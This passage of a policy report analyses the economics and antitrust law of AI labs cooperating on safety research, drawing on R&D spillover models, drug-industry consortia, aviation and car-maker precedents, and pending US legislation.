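| Revenue, August 2026 (You and Bye) | About 33% | At least 1,450, from the top two shares | People who use AI for free |

OpenRouter's figures show why the market looks less concentrated when measured by traffic. *State of AI 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) reports that models whose weights anyone can download, many of them cheap and Chinese, handled 78 percent of its traffic in late November, but closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money. Labs worry about losing paying customers, so the higher concentration figures are probably closer to how they experience the market. The market probably resembles one with three to seven equal firms.

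For comparison, 18 firms with equal sales, as many as in PSTC, would score 556, and 13, as many as in eTOX, would score 769. Actual drug sales are less evenly spread. An index of all drug sales would also mislead, because it would treat a statin and a cancer drug as competitors. A company with 3 percent of total sales can have the only treatment for a rare disease.

AI has a milder version of the same problem. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) found that a few commercial providers dominate some uses, such as translation and programming, while other uses are more open. An organiser also can't tell from market shares how many labs can build a model with the dangerous ability the consortium wants to study.

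### A model of joint research between two rivals

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) sets out a standard economic model of when rivals gain from joint research. In the model, two identical firms sell the same product. Each firm chooses how much research to do, then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's production costs, and some of the benefit reaches its rival for free.

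Before any research, each of the two firms spends $A$ to make one unit of its product. If firm $i$ does $x_i$ units of research, its unit cost falls by $x_i$ and its rival's falls by $\beta x_i$. The spillover rate $\beta$ ranges from 0 (the rival learns nothing) to 1 (the rival learns everything). The research costs $\gamma x_i^2/2$, so each extra unit of research costs more than the last, and a higher $\gamma$ makes research more expensive. The product's price is $a - bQ$, where $Q$ is the two firms' total output, $a$ is the price at which nobody would buy, and $b$ is how much the price falls with each extra unit of output.

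Once the research is done, firm $i$ produces

$$q_i = \frac{(a-A) + (2-\beta)x_i + (2\beta-1)x_j}{3b}$$

The last term in the numerator shows how the rival's research $x_j$ affects firm $i$. This research cuts firm $i$'s costs, but it also cuts the rival's costs, which lets the rival take sales from firm $i$. The two effects cancel when $\beta$ is one half. More research by a rival leaves a firm worse off when $\beta$ is below one half and better off when it is above.

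When the firms choose their research separately, each does

$$x^* = \frac{(a-A)(2-\beta)}{4.5b\gamma - (2-\beta)(1+\beta)}$$

When they choose it together, to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for sales, each does

$$\hat{x} = \frac{(a-A)(1+\beta)}{4.5b\gamma - (1+\beta)^2}$$

Both formulas have the same form:

$$\frac{(a-A)k}{4.5b\gamma - k(1+\beta)}$$

with $k = 2-\beta$ for separate research and $k = 1+\beta$ for joint research. A larger $k$ makes the top bigger and the bottom smaller, so research rises with $k$. Joint research is therefore larger when $1+\beta > 2-\beta$, which means when $\beta > 0.5$.

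Here is an example with $a = 200$, $A = 100$, $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$:

| Spillover rate | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, joint | Profit per firm, separate | Profit per firm, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 26.3 | 15.9 | 1,231 | 1,323 |
| $\beta = 0.8$ | 17.5 | 31.3 | 1,616 | 1,736 |

At 0.8, cooperating raises research by 78 percent. At 0.2, it lowers research by 40 percent but still raises profits by about 7 percent, because each firm stops spending money to take sales from the other. So two labs may be happy to cooperate even if they would do less safety research together than apart. A funder should ask what each lab would have spent on its own.

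The result assumes that cooperation leaves $\beta$ unchanged, but a good consortium would try to raise it. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1990), a short correction to their first paper, notes that spillovers should be larger between members than to outsiders, and could reach 1 if the firms merged their laboratories. Suppose two firms start with $\beta$ at 0.2 and then share everything. In the example, each would do 40 units of research, compared with 26.3 when they worked separately. A venture that shares its results can therefore increase research even where little would have leaked otherwise, though one that only agrees on budgets may reduce it.

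They also expect spillovers to be larger for general research than for work on a specific product, and larger when rivals sell similar products. Both points suggest a fairly high $\beta$ for published safety research at AI labs. It would be lower for methods that depend on how one lab trains its models.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest limitation of this model is that it only covers research that makes products cheaper. A test for deception may not do that, and if it doesn't, a lab has less reason to mind when a rival learns it. Safety techniques vary a great deal in how much they also make AI systems more capable or saleable. The model also ignores harm to bystanders. Both firms could choose the research that suits them best and still do far too little to protect anyone else.

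The firms in the model are also the same size, know exactly what their research will achieve, and do all of it either inside the venture or outside. Real companies do both at once. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* allows for that and finds that shared and private research reinforce each other, and that shared work makes up between 20 and 80 percent of the total. This is mildly encouraging, because a lab that joins a consortium would not have to shut down its own safety team.

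How similar the firms' products are also matters. Buccella, Fanti and Gori studied a version in which each firm decides whether to do research at all, in *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*. If the products are identical, both firms can end up investing even though both would be better off if neither did. That conflict disappears when the products differ enough. AI labs are closer to the case with identical products, and drug companies are closer to the case with different ones.

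d'Aspremont and Jacquemin themselves called their analysis "very partial". The model is useful for deciding which questions to ask about a venture, but it can't predict what Anthropic and OpenAI would do.

### Why a small group is both harder and easier

When one of three equal labs loses a customer, each rival has about a 50 percent chance of winning that customer, compared with about 6 percent among eighteen equal companies. A lab with few rivals therefore loses more by helping any one of them, and it knows which rival it is helping.

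Secrets are also harder to protect in a small group. An honest broker can remove a company's name from an accident report, but if there are only six labs, a reader at one of them has just five others to consider, and the technical details may identify the right one. eTOX could hide a compound's chemical structure and still share useful information, but removing the identifying details from an AI incident report may also remove the explanation of what went wrong.

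On the other hand, a small group is easier to set up. Among six labs, 15 pairs have to trust each other, compared with 153 among 18 companies. The larger drug projects were slow to start. Nearly three years after eTOX began, only half of its companies had contributed their first reports. In a group of six, everyone would soon know who had not contributed.

Each member of a small group also gets a larger share of the benefit. Suppose an accident would cost the industry $100 million in sales, spread in proportion to each firm's size, and a test that costs $20 million to build would prevent it. A company with 5 percent of the market would save only $5 million, so it would not build the test alone, but a lab with a third of the market would save about $33 million, so it would build the test even if every rival then used it for free.

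That argument works only if the accident hurts the whole industry. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) calls this "shared downside" and lists it among five conditions that encourage rivals to cooperate. The others are trust, a shared benefit, little to gain from breaking an agreement and little to lose if a rival breaks it. Close competition makes the last two harder to meet, because a lab that spends an extra month on safety can lose sales to a rival that does not.

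The number of labs matters less than whether the joint work affects which lab customers choose. A shared test for whether models can help make a biological weapon should have very little effect on that choice, and a small group has advantages in building one. Labs would find it much harder to share a method for making models follow instructions reliably with a close rival, because customers would pay for it.

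### Commercial aviation

Commercial aviation shows that close rivals in a very concentrated industry can cooperate on safety. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets, and airlines can often choose between them. Since the late 1990s both have worked with airlines, unions and the US aviation regulator on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies the causes of accidents and agrees on ways to prevent them. US airlines also send flight data to a programme run by MITRE, a non-profit that acts as a neutral intermediary. Each airline can then compare itself with the industry without seeing any one competitor's records.

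But aviation has a strong regulator. A new type of jet cannot carry passengers until a government certifies it, which limits what either manufacturer could gain by cutting corners. OpenAI's 2019 paper notes that airlines benefit commercially from this oversight and from detailed investigation of every incident. Airlines can also share flight data at little competitive risk, since a record of unstable landings would not help a rival win many passengers.

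The aviation example therefore shows that having few rivals doesn't rule out cooperation, but it doesn't show that labs would cooperate without regulation. People sometimes cite nuclear power as an industry that polices itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear companies created and paid for a body that inspects their plants and shares the findings among them. Cooperation was easier for them than it would be for AI labs, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories and had little reason to fear one another.

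Even in aviation, rivals do not always share the damage from an accident. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and Airbus delivered more than twice as many aircraft as Boeing that year. Similarly, a lab whose model leaked customer records might suffer while its rivals gained. Labs would share the damage most after a catastrophe. If a model helped someone kill many people, governments would probably impose harsh rules on every lab.

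### Labs that stay outside

According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the FMF does not include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any startup or smaller company. It has no Chinese members either. Some of this is by design, since the FMF looks for companies that can build or deploy frontier models, are willing to contribute, and have "a proven commitment to AI safety and security" (Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*). These criteria protect members from companies that join only for appearances, but they may also exclude the labs that most need the research.

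The Chinese labs are too close behind to ignore. Chris Meserole, who runs the FMF, told Congress that foreign models once trailed American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trail by 4 to 6. He attributed part of the change to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers' models already handled about 66 percent of OpenRouter traffic in July 2026, by Akimitsu's count.

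Just Security points out that if several US companies have comparable models, a Chinese lab needs access to only one of them to copy its abilities. An agreement to keep a dangerous ability from spreading by restricting access would therefore have to include every lab with such a model, and it would also raise antitrust problems.

Most joint research can go on without one of the labs. Suppose each lab has a 20 percent chance of spotting a new kind of attack in its first week, independently of the others. If two labs share reports, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one of them spots it. With six labs, the chance is 74 percent, and if one of the six leaves, it falls to 67 percent. FMF members already share this sort of information under their 2025 agreement, which covers weaknesses in models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information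 Sharing*). Labs outside the group may see different attacks than members do, in which case their absence would matter more than this calculation suggests.

A shared test needs even fewer members, and once they publish it, SpaceXAI or the Chinese developer Moonshot could use it without joining the consortium. If a model's weights are downloadable, the consortium could download it, remove its refusals and test it without the developer's permission. The consortium would learn about the finished model, but not about how the developer trained it or what stronger versions the developer was using internally. Outsiders can usually test closed models such as Grok only as the company sells them, with safeguards on.

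If a project needs several particular labs, they can sign an agreement that takes effect only when enough of them have joined. A lab might refuse to open its models to rivals if it had to go first, but agree on condition that four others do the same. This condition removes the risk of being the only one to cooperate, but it also gives the last lab needed the bargaining power to hold out for weaker terms.

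SpaceXAI might be easier to bring in than its absence from the FMF suggests. As xAI, it signed the White House accord in September, so it will accept at least some commitments alongside its rivals. Chinese labs are much less likely to join while US officials accuse them of copying American models. A project that depends on Chinese members should probably wait for governments to negotiate, but one that only needs to test Chinese models can start with the weights already public.

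## Checking whether antitrust law allows the venture

Even when rival labs want to work together, their lawyers have to decide whether antitrust law allows it. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are per se illegal, which means courts condemn them without weighing any benefits. A company that loses a private antitrust suit normally pays three times the harm it caused, so lawyers may be nervous even about a case they would probably win.

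A lawyer would first ask whether the companies have an agreement, and then whether it limits what they sell or only covers sharing research. If it only covers sharing research, the lawyer would ask how much of the market the members hold, how many other groups are doing similar research, and whether the venture shuts anyone out.

### Sharing research or limiting output

Labs have made an agreement if they promise one another to delay a model, but not if one lab decides by itself to delay, even if its rivals later do the same. A court can infer such a promise from what the labs say and do, without a signed contract.

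The 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued by the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), use two invented cases to distinguish research from limits on output. In one, two software companies, each with slightly more than 10 percent of the word-processing market, combine their programmers to write a better program than either could alone. The agencies would probably see that as good for competition. In the other, the three major makers of flashlight batteries each have a patent on a battery that lasts 100 years. They expect to make less money if all of them sell it, so they agree to build batteries only with a copper part that the new design can't use. The agencies would probably challenge that agreement as per se illegal, because the companies do no joint work and only agree to keep a product off the market.

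The kidney project was like the word-processing venture, and a shared test for deception would be too. But if the labs also agreed not to release any model that failed the test, they would be much closer to the battery makers, despite their different motive.

### The research act

The US has had a statute on joint research since 1984. The current version, U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993), covers activities including experiments, prototype testing, and the exchange and analysis of research information. Courts must judge such a venture by the rule of reason.

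The members can get a second protection by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. Anyone who later sues over the activities described in the notice can recover only actual damages, instead of three times that amount. In return, the members let the government publish their names and a general description of the work.

In the invented example of the deception test, the lab put its legal risk at $1 million. Suppose that consists of $100,000 in lawyers' fees and a 1 percent chance of losing a suit over $30 million of harm. Damages would be tripled to $90 million, so the expected damages are $900,000. Filing a notification takes some paperwork, but damages would no longer be tripled. The expected damages would fall to $300,000, and the lab's advantage from joining would grow from $1 million to $1.6 million.

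The act doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members produce or sell outside the venture. It also doesn't protect limits on a member's other research, unless the venture reasonably needs them to stop members from misusing its results or one another's confidential information. Such restrictions aren't automatically illegal. If a group writes its test through a standards body, the act's special protection for such bodies doesn't extend to the companies taking part.

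Schnabel and Crane, writing in Just Security, argue that notification generally doesn't help AI labs because the work moves too fast for formal contracts. This is true of an engineer who wants to call a counterpart at another lab about a new attack. But a standing consortium modelled on PSTC would have a written agreement anyway, so it could file a notice without much trouble.

### Market shares and competing research

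The 2000 guidelines included two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a venture. The first applied if the venture and its members together held no more than 20 percent of each market where the venture might affect competition. Two companies with 6 percent each and a venture with 3 percent would qualify with a total of 15 percent, but adding a third company with 6 percent would raise the total to 21 percent and put the venture outside the zone.

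The second zone concerned competition in innovation. It covered a research venture if at least three independent research efforts outside it each had the means and incentive to do work that could substitute for the venture's. Neither zone applied to per se illegal agreements.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, and in 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. The old zones never guaranteed protection, since the U.S. Department of Justice had warned that it could still challenge conduct inside them. According to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), the guidelines influenced company boards but, with a few exceptions, not judges. The numbers are still a rough guide to what US officials once considered harmless.

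The European Union has a similar exemption that remains in force. Competitors can use it if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements*. Companies that don't compete in anything the research could improve or replace have no share limit, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023). Companies over the limit aren't presumed to be breaking the law, but they need an individual assessment.

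The exemption has conditions that AI labs could find harder to accept than the share limit. Every member must get full access to the final results, so a venture that withheld a dangerous finding from some members might not qualify. If members plan to use the results separately, each must also give the others access to any existing know-how that is indispensable for using them, though it may charge for it. Labs could easily do this for a published test, but they would be much less willing to hand over the training secrets that make a safety method work.

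According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023), the European Commission considered requiring three competing research efforts, a test that critics called unworkable. The final regulation has no such condition, but Britain adopted one for competition in innovation.

To apply any of these numbers, a lawyer has to choose the market that the research could affect. Eighteen large drug companies might easily make half the world's drug sales. But a kidney test that everyone can use doesn't help Pfizer's statin compete with Merck's, so the more relevant market is the one for safety tests, where drug companies sell very little.

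The same reasoning helps a shared AI test but not a shared training method, which could improve the models the labs sell. You and Bye's revenue figures for August 2026 imply shares of about 33 percent for Anthropic and 20 percent for OpenAI. Together they exceed both limits, even without the other FMF members. Anthropic exceeds both by itself, so no venture it joined could pass in that market, however small its partners.

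| | 18 drug companies, kidney test | Six FMF members, deception test | Six FMF members, training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market affected | Drug safety tests | Tools for testing AI | AI models |
| Combined share | 5% (assumed) | 15% (assumed, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell such tools) | At least 53% |
| US 20% test (withdrawn) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| EU 25% limit | Pass | Pass | Fail |
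| Research efforts left outside | 7, assuming 25 companies could do the work | At least 3, counting non-profits and government institutes | SpaceXAI, and perhaps some Chinese and European labs |
| US three-efforts test (withdrawn) | Pass | Probably pass | Doubtful |

A plaintiff would argue for a different market. If a court decided that the deception test affected competition between AI models, because labs would use the test to improve their models, the middle column would look like the last one.

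A smaller venture would do better on the three-efforts test. If only Anthropic and OpenAI developed a training method together, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could all still do competing research. The full FMF therefore carries the most antitrust risk, though it might be the best group for finding problems that affect every model.

Failing these tests doesn't make a venture illegal. The US agencies wrote that many ventures outside the zones helped competition or had no effect on it. When judging such ventures, they looked at whether members could still compete, how long the venture would last, and how it kept sensitive information away from people who set prices or plan sales. They also looked at members' investments in one another, which complicates the FMF's case because three of its members own stakes in two others.

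### Companies outside the group

Limiting membership can lead to the opposite complaint, that members are keeping something valuable from their rivals. If government buyers began to require a test that only FMF members could run, a startup could lose contracts just because it wasn't a member. PSTC avoided this problem because any company may use its tests.

A venture can also become more exclusive as it succeeds. In another of the guidelines' hypothetical cases, 25 smaller banks set up a network of cash machines and agree not to join any other. This rule is reasonable when many networks are starting. Ten years later, the venture has 900 banks and 60 percent of the machines in its area, fees have gone up, and the agencies have to ask whether the rule now harms competition.

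Project Glasswing is a current example of the issue. Through this programme, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, so that they could strengthen their defences before others had the same tools. A security company outside the programme could complain that its competitors were getting a product it couldn't buy. Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, since a wider release would have made misuse and copying more likely. US law generally lets a company acting alone choose its customers. The complaint would be much stronger if several labs agreed on whom to refuse, because that could amount to a boycott.

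A consortium can reduce this risk by publishing its membership criteria, admitting anyone who meets them, and licensing its tests to non-members on reasonable terms. However, each new member or licensee is another possible source of leaks.

### When carmakers pooled their pollution research

The most worrying precedent for joint safety research comes from the American car industry. In the 1950s, as Los Angeles smog got worse, carmakers began to study pollution together through their trade association. In 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free. Their collaboration looked a lot like a drug safety consortium.

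In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the association, accusing them of using the arrangement to delay progress. One allegation concerned a device that stops engine fumes from escaping through the crankcase. The government alleged that the companies agreed in 1961 not to install it outside California until the 1963 models, and that they could have installed it a year earlier and some were willing to.

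The government also alleged that in 1964 the carmakers tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. That plan failed when the state approved devices made by outside suppliers. The carmakers then managed to fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

The companies admitted nothing, and the case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree barred the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential research about those controls. It also required them to license the patents covered by their agreement, without royalties, to anyone who asked.

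The allegations never went to trial, but carmakers may have wanted to delay pollution controls because they made cars more expensive and few buyers would pay extra for them. Each company was therefore better off if none of its rivals fitted them first. Drug companies had no reason to delay a better kidney test, since they wanted to use it themselves. AI labs could be in the carmakers' position with a safeguard that makes a model slower or more likely to refuse requests.

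In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

An AI venture can guard against this by letting every member adopt results as soon as it wants and exceed the group's standard. It should also avoid giving regulators a single industry view of what is technically possible. California made progress because someone outside the group could show that the carmakers' timetable was too slow.

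### Agreements to slow down models

The government accused the carmakers of delaying a safety measure, whereas some AI labs are considering whether to delay their products for safety. Drug safety consortia never needed an agreement to delay products, because the maker or the regulator can stop a harmful drug without asking other companies to stop theirs.

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk of a pause depends on how the labs arrange it. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test models for dangerous abilities. When one model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models until they have found and fixed the problem. The antitrust risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, but a court could treat a binding agreement as an illegal limit on output.

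Each lab could instead make a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. The terms that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and ways to check on one another, are also good evidence of an agreement.

Labs could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead concedes that judges might be more sympathetic in a case about AI, because a disaster could kill people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers would be reluctant to spend years in court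 testing that defence.

Four consumers filed the first such case, a proposed class action called *Buist v. Anthropic*, in federal court in California on 18 September 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

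The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the companies' own public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating.

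The plaintiffs will still have to persuade a court that these statements amount to an agreement, and that the agreement covered the pace of development. Working together for several weeks could mean research rather than an agreement on pace. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. US law generally protects rivals that lobby together.

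Whatever happens in court, the suit is a reason to keep research separate from release decisions. A consortium's founding agreement can state that each lab alone decides what to release and when. Its staff can refuse to discuss launch dates, and members can keep their sales managers out of meetings. If Congress required labs to stop at some danger threshold, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

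### Whether labs need an exemption

Meserole, the head of the FMF, also told Congress that antitrust worries had limited even defensive work. He said FMF members had been cautious about discussing how to detect attempts to copy their models by distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". Schnabel and Crane quote this testimony in Just Security.

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed a remedy, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let companies share information and help one another with six kinds of serious risk, including theft by a hostile country, AI help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and AI that escapes human oversight. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit a model if they told the Justice Department in writing first.

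Companies that used the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that their exclusive purpose was to reduce the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the work serving any other purpose. A deception test would probably qualify. A training method that made models both safer and more popular with customers might not, so the bill might not cover some of the research that rivals are most reluctant to share. The notices to the Justice Department would also be secret, whereas under the research act the public learns who has joined a venture and roughly what it does.

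The bill has some support in both parties. The House version had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). But the bill hasn't got far since its introduction on 23 July 2026, and Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists the Senate version as in the Judiciary Committee. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one point in 2026. Labs should check the defence bill's final text before relying on that exemption.

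The model for the Schiff and Banks bill is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing genuine information about cyber threats. Some companies still hesitated, because a statement from two federal agencies could not stop private or state lawsuits. Congress passed an exemption 20 months later, as part of the 2015 Act. Schnabel and Crane concede that the exemption may have changed little about what was legal, but say it made companies far more certain about the law. The exemption is not permanent, and ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that disputes had held up a long-term renewal.

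Schnabel and Crane think that AI labs need the same certainty, and that new agency guidance alone would leave them open to lawsuits like Buist. They developed an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral about it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, also favours clearer protection but sees several ways to provide it. Congress could write a similar exemption or amend the research act to allow temporary, reviewable limits on output. The agencies could also publish new guidelines, which would be quicker.

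Critics suspect that the labs are asking for more than they need. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption, and most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete.

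The Chamber asked only about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities, so the answers are weak evidence about joint research. The critics have the better argument about a pause, because the carmakers show how easily an industry can agree to a delay that suits it. A narrow exemption for sharing information about threats carries less of that danger, and the limits in the Schiff and Banks bill seem adequate for it. Congress could pass that exemption without the part about delays.

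### How much of the obstacle is law

For research like the kidney project, the obstacle is mostly uncertainty about what antitrust law allows. The rule of reason already applies, and a consortium can limit the damages it might owe by filing a notice. When Congress expanded the research act in 1993, it found that companies may have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as a barrier to joint innovation, according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that much the same is true of AI, and that labs have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

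The labs' behaviour supports him. FMF members share some threat information, and Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. They tested only models already on sale, which Felstead suggests may have been because they feared regulators. Testing unreleased models would carry more legal risk, because a rival could learn what a lab planned to release and when. An honest broker could run the tests and withhold those details.

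Legal uncertainty can still stop a project, and a company's lawyers have little to gain by approving one. New guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, but Buist shows why labs also worry about private plaintiffs, whom the agencies don't control.

The law itself is the main problem for an agreement to slow models. Better guidance might persuade the agencies to leave the labs alone, but only Congress could reliably protect them from everyone else. Joint action against distillation has elements of both problems. Labs can probably share the signs of an attack now, but if they agree to cut off the same customers, they may be organising a boycott.

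A lab that doesn't want to help its rivals can also use antitrust as an excuse. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that competition and personal feuds may keep the labs apart. A funder can test whether antitrust is the real obstacle by offering to pay for outside lawyers and asking the labs to file a notice under the research act. If a lab still refuses to join a project that only shares research, it probably has another reason.

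## Separating safety techniques from techniques that make models more capable

A lab might also refuse because the research would help its rivals build better products. A method that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful, so a lab that shares the method gives away part of what it sells. Capability spillover is the extent to which a safety technique also makes a model more capable or easier to sell. (It differs from the spillover rate β in the model of two rivals, which measured how much one firm's research helps the other.) Drug companies had little reason to worry about improving their rivals' products in the kidney project, because a test for kidney damage doesn't make anyone's drug work better.

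### What drug companies shared in eTOX

eTOX, the European project in which thirteen companies pooled old animal studies, had to separate what the companies could share from what they sold. Briggs, Cases and colleagues (2012), in *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology*, describe how it began. In 2008 a group of drug safety scientists realised that their companies together held the largest collection of unpublished animal toxicity data in existence. No company was getting much use from its own part of it. The reports sat in archives, and none of the thirteen could have said which kind of liver damage was most common across its own rat studies.

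Sharing these results cost the companies little because they had already paid for the studies. They were much more protective of the chemistry. A drug company's main assets are what it knows about the structure of its compounds and how they act on the body. Each company therefore sorted its data into four classes, which Cases and colleagues set out:

| Class | What the other companies could see |
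|---|---|
| Public | Everything, as could any outsider who asked |
| Non-confidential | The chemical structure and the toxicity results |
| Confidential | The toxicity results only |
| Private | Nothing, though the owner could use the data to check the project's predictions |

Lhasa Limited, the honest broker, held the structures of confidential compounds. Scientists building the prediction software could use them only under a secrecy agreement. Every partner promised not to try to work out a hidden structure from the data it received.

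Getting permission was still slow because most companies needed their research heads and patent staff to approve sharing each structure or report. Companies also disagreed about what was sensitive. Some worried most about drugs already on the market, and others about drugs in development. Even an abandoned compound could be sensitive, since it might later turn out to treat a different disease.

At the start, the companies estimated that about 10,700 reports were eligible, and by August 2014 the database held data from 3,046. The two counts don't cover exactly the same kinds of study, but the companies probably contributed well under half of what they could have. *eTRANSAFE* (Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022), a paper about eTOX's successor, describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every member benefits from a large pool, but each reduces its own risk by contributing as little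 as possible.

eTOX still worked, because a toxicity result reveals little about how to make a drug. A rival that learns that an unnamed compound damaged rats' livers can't copy the compound.

### The precompetitive line has moved

Drug companies didn't always agree that data like this was precompetitive. Contreras and Vertinsky find that people in the industry increasingly treat the precompetitive boundary as something companies choose. Early projects stayed far from any product. In the SNP Consortium, which began in 1999, ten drug companies reportedly paid $3 million each towards a map of common genetic variations. The consortium published the map without giving members a head start, partly to stop anyone from patenting it. Members could still patent discoveries they made with the map.

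Later projects moved closer to the market. One looked for genes that make people react badly to approved drugs, and another looks for molecules in the body that new drugs could act on. A proposal called Arch2POCM would have made all research precompetitive through Phase II trials, which test whether a drug works in a fairly small group of patients.

Contreras and Vertinsky also point out that a tool drug companies are willing to share may be another company's product. In AI, a free shared test could likewise take business from companies that sell tests.

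AI labs have moved in the opposite direction, towards sharing less. In 2020 OpenAI published details of how it designed and trained GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to the computing power and data used to train it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* cites both and calls for a return to that openness. Since companies in both industries have changed their minds before, an organiser shouldn't treat a lab's first answer about what it will share as final.

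### When safety training improves the product

Training from human feedback began partly as safety work. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The lab then trains the original model to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Researchers hoped this would make models do what people intend.

OpenAI used the method on GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

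The small model was better than the large one at doing what people asked, which customers will pay for, but it hadn't learned more about the world. OpenAI used the same kind of training for ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

More accurate refusals are another example. If a lab finds a way to make its model refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, it has made the model safer and improved the product. To a customer with a harmless request, a model that refuses is no more useful than one that lacks the ability to help.

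*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two problems that spillover creates. Shared research can help one rival state catch up with another, or it can make everyone's models more capable. A lab will worry mostly about helping a rival, while a foundation that funds safety research may worry more about speeding up the whole field, because that could leave less time to deal with the dangers.

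### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely common safety tests track general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put them on a common scale. They then used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that best captured the differences between models. This sum, the capability score, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the scores.

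They then ranked the models by capability score and by their result on each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. With $n$ models and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100 percent and opposite ones give −100 percent. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, the correlation is 90 percent.

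In the results below, a higher score on the safety test always means a safer model.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judging model rates as helpful | 78.7% |
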